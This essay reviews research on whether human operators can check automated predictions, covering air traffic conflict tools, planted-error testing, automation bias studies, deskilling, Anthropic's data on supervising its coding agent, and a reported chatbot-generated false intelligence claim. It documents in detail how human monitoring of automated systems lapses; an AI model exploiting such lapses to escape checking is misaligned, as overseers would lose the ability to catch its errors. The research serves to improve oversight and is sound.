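The tool can also show the controller which pairs to check. Pérez-Castán and colleagues' version lists conflicts and, separately, "situations of interest", which are pairs with a predicted separation of less than 10 miles and 1,000 feet. The second list would include the pair from the earlier example, which had a predicted separation of 5.7 miles and a true separation of 4.5. A controller who compared the measured speeds for every listed pair would find the mistake. That controller would still be trusting the tool not to be wrong by more than 5 miles, because a real conflict with a predicted separation of more than 10 miles would appear on neither list.

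### Test procedures

A time budget shows only whether a check is possible. To find out whether operators can do the check, a tester can ask them for their own prediction before showing the system's answer. Srivastava and colleagues used this procedure in a simulated Mars landing, where participants judged whether a probe's planned trajectory was safe and could revise that judgment after seeing the computer's answer. The study had two phases, with 90 participants in each. The computer was always right in one phase and right 60% of the time in the other, where it failed under a condition the researchers didn't reveal. Participants who received information about the satellites, weather and entry angle beforehand made better initial and final judgments and were better at working out when the computer failed.

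Only the phase with errors could show whether people detect them. The experiment also had no time limit, so it can't show how well they would do with little time. A test like this also makes people form a judgment that they might skip at work, so a good score shows that an operator can check the predictions, but not that they usually do.

Another procedure is to plant known errors in a simulation and count how many the operators catch. The errors should match ways the real tool could fail, such as using an old wind forecast, leaving out an aircraft, or proposing a turn that causes a second conflict. The simulation also needs plenty of correct predictions, since an operator who rejects everything catches every error. The tester therefore needs to measure both the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions rejected.

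Testers need to plant many errors to measure precisely how often operators catch them. An operator who misses one error in seven would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in 20. But if errors come up every few minutes, operators learn to expect them. If the real tool fails once a month, they will probably catch a smaller share of errors at work than they did in the test.

A third option is to pause a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask the operator about the near future, such as which aircraft will come within 10 miles of each other in the next five minutes, or where a particular aircraft will be in three minutes. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Testers should score the answers against what happens when the simulation continues, and some of the pauses should fall at moments when the tool is wrong. Otherwise, an operator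 who has memorised the tool's predictions scores as well as one who worked them out. The method also tests memory, so a controller who habitually reads speeds off the screen may do badly when it is blank but still check predictions well when it is live.

The tester should also time the checks and compare them with the decision window, paying more attention to the slow checks than to the average. If checks average 20 seconds but one in ten takes 40, a 30-second countdown will regularly cut checks short. Checks will take longer in real work than in a quiet simulation, because controllers also talk to pilots and coordinate with colleagues.

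When operators miss a planted error, the tester can help find the cause by repeating the test with a similar error and one change. If they catch the error with the clock stopped, they were short of time. If they catch it once the measured speeds are on the screen, they were missing data. If they catch it with six aircraft instead of 20, there were too many interactions. If none of these changes helps, the tester can give the scenario to a controller who still does the task by hand. If that controller catches the error, the operators' skill has probably faded. If not, this kind of prediction may be one that nobody can check.

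### Why approval rates and trust scores mislead

Approval rates are much easier to collect than any of this, because the system logs them automatically. But, as with the three controllers earlier, you can't tell from a log whether an operator checks the predictions. This is true even when the approval rate exactly matches the tool's accuracy. If a tool is right 70% of the time, an operator who approves 70% of its outputs at random matches that rate but catches only 30% of the errors.

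*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much these measures can differ. The researchers asked 162 members of the US public to judge answers that an AI had extracted from three science articles. They had planted plausible errors, so that on average 30% of the answers were wrong. Depending on their group, participants could consult the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or a language model's explanation of the answer.

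The share of errors caught follows from the published averages. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, then

errors caught = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) / 2*w*

| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught (calculated) | Trust in the AI, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | 4.1 |
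| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | 4.3 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and people were about equally confident in all three groups. But those with an explanation missed more than half of the errors, which they made up for overall by accepting nearly all of the correct answers. They also trusted the AI most, so an assessor who went by trust scores would have picked the worst of the three designs. With a 30-second limit per answer, the design with explanations would also have been the only one fast enough on average.

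Trust scores collected when the assistant is right also can't show whether operators would catch a mistake. The maritime survey's 66 respondents rated their trust in an assistant after an easy collision-avoidance scenario and again after an ambiguous one. The scores hardly differed, but the assistant was right both times, so respondents had no mistake to catch.

### Whether explanations restore the ability

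Designers often add explanations so that people can check an AI's answers, but the result of Irons and colleagues suggests that this can fail. Fok and Weld (2023) offer a reason in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters much less.

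Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI claims that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path is slow, but anyone can follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions take very long to find but are quick to check. Fok and Weld also calculate how much perfect checking would improve accuracy. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and a person who rejects its answer is right with probability *h*, together they are right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. An AI that is right only 10% of the time would still raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82% if the person could always tell when it was right.

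Unlike the path through the maze, most explanations do not let a person check the answer. A program that classifies film reviews might call a review positive and highlight the praise for the special effects, although the reviewer goes on to say that the film was terrible. The highlighted words make the wrong answer seem credible. An AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, which the person then wrongly rejects.

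Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that five involved explanations that let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the human and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and its confidence was enough to achieve this without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were published.

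In air traffic control, their argument applies differently to different claims. If a tool warns of a conflict and shows both aircraft's measured speeds and distances to the crossing point, the controller can verify the warning. If it claims that there are no conflicts, the controller has to check all 30 or 190 pairs. To verify a claim that one turn is best, the controller also needs to see the alternatives. Fok and Weld make the same point about a maze with several exits, where a path to one exit doesn't prove that it is the nearest. Controllers can only partly verify any prediction about the future, because they can check that a conflict follows from the present speeds but not that the pilots will keep to them.

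*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments on the role of effort, with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong answers.

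In the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see a highlighted path, but the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because it was tedious to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people tried this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that over-reliance is not inevitable.

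This fits the later experiment by Irons and colleagues better than it first appears, because people who were given explanations could read them quickly but couldn't open the article to verify them. The three paragraphs, by contrast, came from the article itself. The experiment also put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A model that presented the case for and against each answer might do less harm.

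*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether these were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided or when the wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies. According to *VArify* (2026), an earlier study found that even specialists in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) could trust wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

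In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones by having 19 students judge solutions to maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. That is a gap of four judgments out of 152 in each condition, so the reasoning may well have made no difference.

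Their larger tests used other language models as readers. When a more accurate model wrote the justifications, these readers often found its mistakes harder to spot, possibly because it gave more convincing reasoning for its wrong answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a language model is only a stand-in for a human reader, but the result is still a reason to repeat the planted-error test after a system improves. Rewording the justifications didn't help, and neither did making them express the right amount of confidence. Outside information did help, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same maths problem or the result of a separate fact-check.

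Procter and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in preliminary sessions where controllers thought aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant. Hawk had marked one aircraft because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, which closes a gap by one mile in five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was being too cautious. This counts as a check because they used their own knowledge of traffic to judge what the agent had treated as important. Falcon's display also included its complete plans, which the controllers found harder to interpret. However, the researchers didn't count how many errors the controllers caught or missed.

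More detailed explanations may have to wait until after the event, because they are little use to a controller who has 30 seconds to accept or reject a turn. Mallard, the agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), keeps a history of each conflict, the strategy it selected and the resulting changes of plan. Its designers intend this history for reviewing scenarios afterwards, so that instructors and controllers can look for poor choices.

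## What happens to operators who stop checking

Operators who can check a tool's predictions often stop checking once it has been right for long enough. Each skipped check saves a little effort and causes no problems until the tool fails. To find out what happens then, researchers have deliberately switched decision aids off or made them give wrong advice.

### Taking over from an aid that has stopped

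In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave participants different amounts of control over decisions in a navigation task. The participants worked with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying experts' rules. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide, and their level of control was a major factor in how much awareness they had lost. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that this slowdown was greatest in a group whose expert system needed only their consent.

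Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from working things out to reading results. This can happen well before any skill fades. If the conflict tool goes blank, a controller who has only read "5.7 miles" off the display has to start the calculation from the speeds. The delay may not matter if the controller has six minutes to decide, but it could use up all the time if there are only 30 seconds.

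Endsley and David Kaber, also a human factors researcher, compared a range of ways to divide a simulated control task between a person and a computer in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, people had the most trouble returning to manual control after using aids that carried out the actions for them.

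### Following an aid that is wrong

Operators know when an aid stops working, but they get no such signal when it keeps running and gives a wrong answer.

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers with and without an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The simulated traffic followed a proposal called free flight, in which pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and are mainly responsible for keeping clear of nearby aircraft. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

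These professionals could do the task unaided, so lack of ability does not explain the result. They were in the same position as the controller whose tool shows nothing for the aircraft flying at 492 knots. But the comparison covers only one conflict, so it can't show how much worse the controllers would do over a whole shift.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or its silence, even when other available evidence contradicts it. Complacency is monitoring a system too little because one assumes that it works. An operator who acts on a wrong output makes an error of commission, and one who fails to act because the system is silent makes an error of omission.

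*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues as an example of an error of commission. During an engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

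Experience does not reliably protect people from relying too much on automation. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from a computer made both beginner and expert radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. People also rely too much on automation when they have only one task to do. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, lists errors of omission in computer-assisted mammography and errors of commission in prescribing.

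### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

The experiments by Manzey and colleagues help explain how people come to follow wrong advice, because the researchers recorded which evidence each person looked at. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm went off, each student had to identify which of nine possible faults had occurred and order the right repair. They also had to log carbon dioxide readings every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

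One group of 14 students worked by hand throughout. Three other groups of 14 each had an aid for two hours in the middle of the session. One aid gave a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the most autonomous carried out those actions itself once the student approved. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the 19th wrongly.

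| What the aid did | Seconds to identify a fault | Seconds with oxygen out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 | 142.5 | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions | 28.5 | 137.6 | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out after approval | 20.9 | 103.1 | 5 of 14 |

Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 diagnosed the 19th fault correctly. Yet the students with an aid got more of the 19 faults right, about 18.6 on average compared with 17.3, because the students working by hand made mistakes on 9% of the ordinary faults. Someone who judged the aid by total accuracy would recommend it, and would be right unless misdiagnosing a fault like the 19th does much more harm than misdiagnosing an ordinary one.

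Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error slowed down when a reading did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students and only the most autonomous aid, to find out what people who accept a wrong diagnosis have noticed. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had looked at and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these four remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was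 far too low. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed it anyway, and could not clearly say why.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people do not consult the evidence against an output, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know about the evidence but defer to the system. They regard the weak form as something like negligence. The four students who looked without noticing do not quite fit either description. They followed the instructions, so calling them negligent seems harsh. Their behaviour also shows that a record of which data an operator opened does not prove that the operator checked the output independently, although it is better evidence than an approval rate.

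Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Of these, 2 of 44 accepted its later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. It made no clear difference whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times just before the wrong diagnosis. After the early mistake, students' stated trust fell sharply, then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered, at least over two hours, and they checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group.

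### Whether more autonomy makes the losses worse

The table above shows no clear relation between the aid's degree of autonomy and the number of students it misled, though one would be hard to detect in groups this small. Five out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%. Students using the most autonomous aid did approve diagnoses sooner. When a full check of a complicated fault involved adjusting the system to see how it responded, they were also more likely to skip that step.

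Two earlier experiments, which Manzey and colleagues describe, did find larger losses with more autonomy. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested how pilots in a simulator handled ice on the aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than without one when it was right, but worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel the aircraft moving in a way that contradicted the advice. The loss was larger with the aid that recommended an action. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found something similar in a simulated military command task in 2007, where decisions suffered most if the aid had named a single best option.

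In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, however, the most autonomous aid repaired faults by itself unless the operator vetoed the repair within a fixed time. People using it spent more time checking diagnoses and were better at taking over after a complete failure than people whose aid only gave advice. This may be because approving a repair quickly would not have made it start any sooner. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure differed between the groups and that practice also affected the results.

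In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They found that as systems did more, people performed better in routine work and reported less workload, but lost situation awareness and did worse after a failure. The losses grew most when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action. For the conflict tools described earlier, that is the step from warning of a conflict to ranking possible turns. A controller who gets only a warning still has to understand the traffic well enough to think of a turn.

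Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that this trade-off exists in complex workplaces. They have studied process plant operators in realistic simulators for 20 years. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students, and they tabulate these four alongside one of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked with four levels of automated procedures.

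| Participants | Simulator | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their speciality | Commercial | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | Laboratory, with futuristic scenarios | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | Medium realism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | Full-scale | 1 | – | – | – |
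| Nuclear plant operators | Full-scale | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are rank correlations between the degree of autonomy and each outcome. A value of 1 means the outcome rose with every increase in autonomy, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means no consistent pattern. A dash means the table gives no value. If an experiment compares three degrees of autonomy, −0.82 can mean that performance fell at one step and stayed level at the other. The method ignores the size of the differences, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about it.

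The table seriously weakens the claim that routine performance improves with autonomy, since it did so in only one of the five experiments. The nuclear operators' situation awareness also improved, with a large effect, contrary to the trade-off. But the table has only one value for failures, a 0 for air traffic controllers, even though Metzger and Parasuraman reported that inaccurate automation made controllers worse at detecting a conflict. The row for pilots includes how much the icing aids helped, but not the harm they did when they were wrong. So at least two of the five experiments found that professionals do worse with a faulty aid than with none, and Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did worst when the faulty aid was the more autonomous one.

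### What could explain the difference

Expertise might explain why Jamieson and Skraaning's operators did better than students. Licensed operators know their plant from years of work and have many ways to notice trouble, whereas Manzey and colleagues' students had known theirs for a day. If expertise is the reason, students should do better with longer training, and professionals should recover equally well from a failure at every degree of autonomy.

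What the system automates may also matter. A nuclear operator already knows the steps of a written procedure, so software that carries them out may leave the operator more attention for the plant. An aid that diagnoses faults takes over the part of the work that keeps a person informed. If this explanation is right, licensed operators would also lose situation awareness when software diagnoses faults for them.

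The simplest possibility is that the experiments measured different things. Most of the evidence for harm comes from moments when an aid failed or was wrong, and the table has no figure for such moments for most of the realistic experiments. Realistic studies also tend to be small, because licensed operators and full-scale simulators are scarce, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. To settle the question, researchers would have to test professional operators with the same aid at several degrees of autonomy, make it fail at each one, and measure recovery from a shutdown separately from detection of wrong advice.

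Jamieson and Skraaning wrote their paper in reply to Kaber, who had defended levels of automation as a basis for design. Kaber agrees with them that experiments have given inconsistent results, that research should move closer to real working conditions, and that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He would still keep the levels, because he thinks designers find them useful and human factors researchers have nothing better to offer. He wants more detailed models and more data to support them.

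Jamieson and Skraaning reply that more detail won't help if the concept itself is faulty. They cite a working group's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which described airlines that adopted fixed levels of automation and later dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not fit a single scale. They admit they have no replacement theory and prefer to build prototypes and test them with operators in realistic conditions.

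Neither side claims that a designer can tell from a system's level of autonomy how much harm a failure will do. An air traffic service choosing between the warning and the ranked turns has good reason to suspect that a wrong ranking will do more harm than a wrong warning, but it would have to measure the difference with its own controllers.

### Losing the skill

Laboratory experiments are too short to show much of the skill loss that Bainbridge predicted, though Manzey and colleagues saw a hint of it. After two hours with an aid, all their students went back to working by hand. Those who had carried out the repairs themselves were better at keeping the oxygen in range than at the start, thanks to the practice. Those whose aid had made the repairs were slightly worse. All three groups could still diagnose faults as well as before, but the software had not entirely taken over that task. Manzey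 and colleagues warn that the loss may be greater over months and years than over a few hours.

*Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* cites studies that found such losses in pilots' fine motor skills and flight planning. Recent evidence also comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how well doctors who were used to such a system performed without it.

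A study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. If the patients in the two periods were similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

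A drop of this size is unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational, so another change between the two periods could have caused it. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, or the doctors may have had more work and less time for each examination. Only 19 doctors took part, all of them very experienced, so the results might differ for beginners. The researchers also could not tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were searching less carefully because they had come to expect marks on the screen. Doctors who were searching less carefully might recover as soon as they know the system is off, while those who had lost skill would need practice.

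Three months is also far shorter than the years of monitoring that Bainbridge had in mind.

### Drivers and programmers

Drivers can have only a few seconds to act after noticing a problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a Volvo Cars experiment in which 76 people supervised a car that steered and braked by itself on a test track. After about half an hour of faultless driving, an obstacle appeared that the car would not avoid, and 21 of the drivers hit it.

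The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle, so a system that monitors only a driver's eyes would have classed them as attentive. The researchers' methods for keeping drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel did not prevent the crashes. Many of the drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. They resemble the students who opened the right reading and did not take it in, except that some of these drivers did see the obstacle and still waited for the car to act.

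People who supervise AI agents have more time, and they seem to change how they check as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports usage data from its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each of the agent's actions or let it proceed without asking. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

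Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users had stopped checking every step and instead watched for moments when the agent needed correction, though their approvals alone would look like complacency. The data fit that interpretation, but they do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they checked no better. Users who found the agent unreliable may have given up on it before they became experienced. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people can supervise its agents.

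### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error had got past several people in the US military (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the military with a false claim generated by a chatbot. The claim was that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

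According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four people told CNN that the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered where it had come from. One source called it "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

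An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Military officials trust reports in that format and would have had no reason to ask whether a chatbot had identified the cargo, so the second step probably made the error harder to spot.

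CNN's account rests entirely on anonymous sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated responded to a request for comment, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the incident "would appear to be a textbook example" of automation bias. That may be right, but he also notes that CNN does not say exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how the officials found the mistake. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, automation bias requires available evidence against the system's output. If the manifest listed the real cargo and the analyst did not read it, the incident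 fits the definition. If nothing available to the analyst contradicted the chatbot, the analyst relied on an output they could not check, and the mistake was passing it on as established fact.

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to select targets in Gaza. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong in up to 10% of cases. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts had no reasonable time to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to the way the military used the system, not to automation bias. Analysts who neglect available evidence can be more careful, but if they have only a few seconds for each target, the military has to change their working conditions.

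CNN's sources believe the problem goes beyond one analyst. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and officials said there was no single set of standards for verifying what the tools produce. Some officials also said AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster. These are impressions, and nobody has published figures on how often American analysts pass on an AI's mistakes. In this case, officials still had time to ask where the claim about the cargo came from, and they stopped the operation by doing so.

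## How to decide when a prediction may be relied on unchecked

A controller with 190 pairs of aircraft to watch can't examine every prediction closely, so someone has to decide which ones to leave unchecked. The obvious place to start is accuracy, the share of a system's outputs that are right. Researchers have calculated the minimum accuracy at which an aid starts to be useful, but that is a much lower standard than being safe to follow without a check.

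### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored 35 comparisons by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's accuracy. The line crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. An aid less than 70% accurate was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

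The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know whether its conflict-prediction software was accurate enough to show to more controllers. To help answer this, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, did a similar analysis of 12 studies, including nine that Wickens and Dixon had used. Rein's team measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%.

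Both analyses included only experiments in which people could see all the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. The threshold therefore estimates how accurate an aid has to be before people who can check it against the raw data do better than people who have only the raw data. An operator who followed a 65% accurate aid without checking would be wrong 35 times in 100.

The threshold is weakly supported even for its own purpose. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and without those two there would be no crossover to estimate. The same research group ran both, using similar tasks. Only one study tested air traffic control, and its certified controllers did about as well with an aid that was right 67% of the time as with no aid, and moderately better with one that was right 75% of the time. Most of the other studies used people with no expertise in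 the task. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers already perform so well that an aid with 80% or even 90% accuracy might make them perform worse.

Two equally accurate aids can also have very different effects. In one of the experiments, students did a flight task with an aid that was right 60% of the time. One version detected every event but gave a false alarm in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong. The other gave no false alarms but missed 80% of the events. The false alarms made the students much worse at their other tasks, while the misses had no statistically significant effect.

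*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* reports an experiment with 24 participants in simulated traffic, half of it medium and half heavy for separate groups of 12. Participants performed better and had a lower workload with a tool that detected conflicts and advised on resolving them, even when the tool was unreliable. Their situation awareness did not fall. They trusted the unreliable tool less but depended on it just as much. That did no harm on average here, but it means that people who notice a tool's mistakes don't necessarily rely on it less.

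People can also benefit too little from a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants used an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if it made both kinds of error equally often, and they could see how certain each of its judgments was. They still performed almost as badly as the least efficient way of combining two judgments would predict, mainly because they gave the aid's advice too little weight. Pairs of humans combined their judgments more efficiently.

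### What counts as a correct prediction

Accuracy is especially hard to interpret when conflicts are rare. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 100 are heading for a conflict. It detects 95% of the conflicts and gives a false alarm for 2% of the other pairs.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No conflict | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
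| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The tool is right about 9,797 pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. But only 95 of its 293 warnings are correct, so its positive predictive value is 32%. When it gives no warning, it is right 99.95% of the time. A useless tool that never gave a warning would have a higher accuracy, about 99%.

The 98% also depends on which pairs the evaluator includes. Suppose 9,000 of them are so far apart that no controller would worry about them, and the tool correctly gives no warning for any of these. Without them, the tool is right about 797 of 1,000 pairs, and its accuracy drops to 80%. If the evaluator also leaves out the other pairs for which the tool correctly gave no warning, its accuracy drops to 32%, or 95 out of 298. The same tool can therefore score far above or far below the 70% threshold, depending on which pairs are counted.

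The FAA ran into this problem with its Conflict Probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead. Engineers tested it on recorded traffic from the Washington area, shifting flight times to create enough conflicts. They counted about 17,000 encounters, in which two aircraft came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. Rein and colleagues calculated that, at the best settings, accuracy was 96.4% counting all correct non-alerts and 19.2% counting none. In a similar test with Chicago traffic, the figures were 94.8% and 24.4%.

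They could not say which figure to compare with the threshold. A controller would not worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart, so the higher figure gives the software credit for easy cases. The lower figure gives it no credit for recognising that a close pair is safe. The experiments behind the threshold had not counted such cases consistently.

In the Washington test, new settings raised the probe's positive predictive value from 10.5% to 19.8%, cutting false alarms per correct alert from about nine to four. This measure is easier for a controller to interpret, but it also depends on how common conflicts are. If only 10 of the 10,000 pairs in the example above were in conflict, less than 5% of the tool's warnings would be correct, even though the tool was just as good. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between positive predictive value and how much an aid helped people,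 so they couldn't set a minimum for it. They also point out that controllers might want to hear about some pairs that count as false alarms.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check a prediction depends on how often such predictions are wrong, but also on what the check can achieve. A check pays if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *M*

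Here *p* is the probability that the prediction is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check corrects a wrong prediction, and *L* is the loss avoided by correcting it. The check itself causes a loss *c*, which includes the attention it takes from other work. Finally, *f* is the chance that the check leads the operator to override a correct prediction, and *M* is the resulting loss.

Suppose a tool is wrong once in 500 predictions (*p* = 0.002) and correcting an error avoids a loss of 10,000, in whatever unit the air traffic service uses. A check costs 4, and the controller wrongly overrides 1% of correct predictions, at a cost of 200 each time. The right-hand side is then about 6. The check is worth making if it corrects half of the errors, which prevents an average loss of 10 per prediction, but not if it corrects only a fifth, which prevents an average loss of 4.

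| Errors the check corrects | Loss prevented per prediction | Cost per prediction | Expected loss with the check | Expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 6 | 22 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 80% | 16 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

The tool is equally dangerous in all three rows, with an expected loss of 20 per prediction when nobody checks. The top row means only that this particular check is useless, not that the tool may be run unchecked. The service can look for a better check, improve the tool, or stop using it. It should accept the loss of 20 only if that loss is tolerable in itself, which the rule can't determine.

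Operators who rely on a tool for years may get worse at checking it. With the same costs, a check that corrects half of the errors is worthwhile if the tool is wrong more than about 1.2 times in 1,000 predictions, but one that corrects a fifth is worthwhile only if the tool is wrong more than 3 times in 1,000. So as operators lose skill, the rule leads to less accurate tools being left unchecked.

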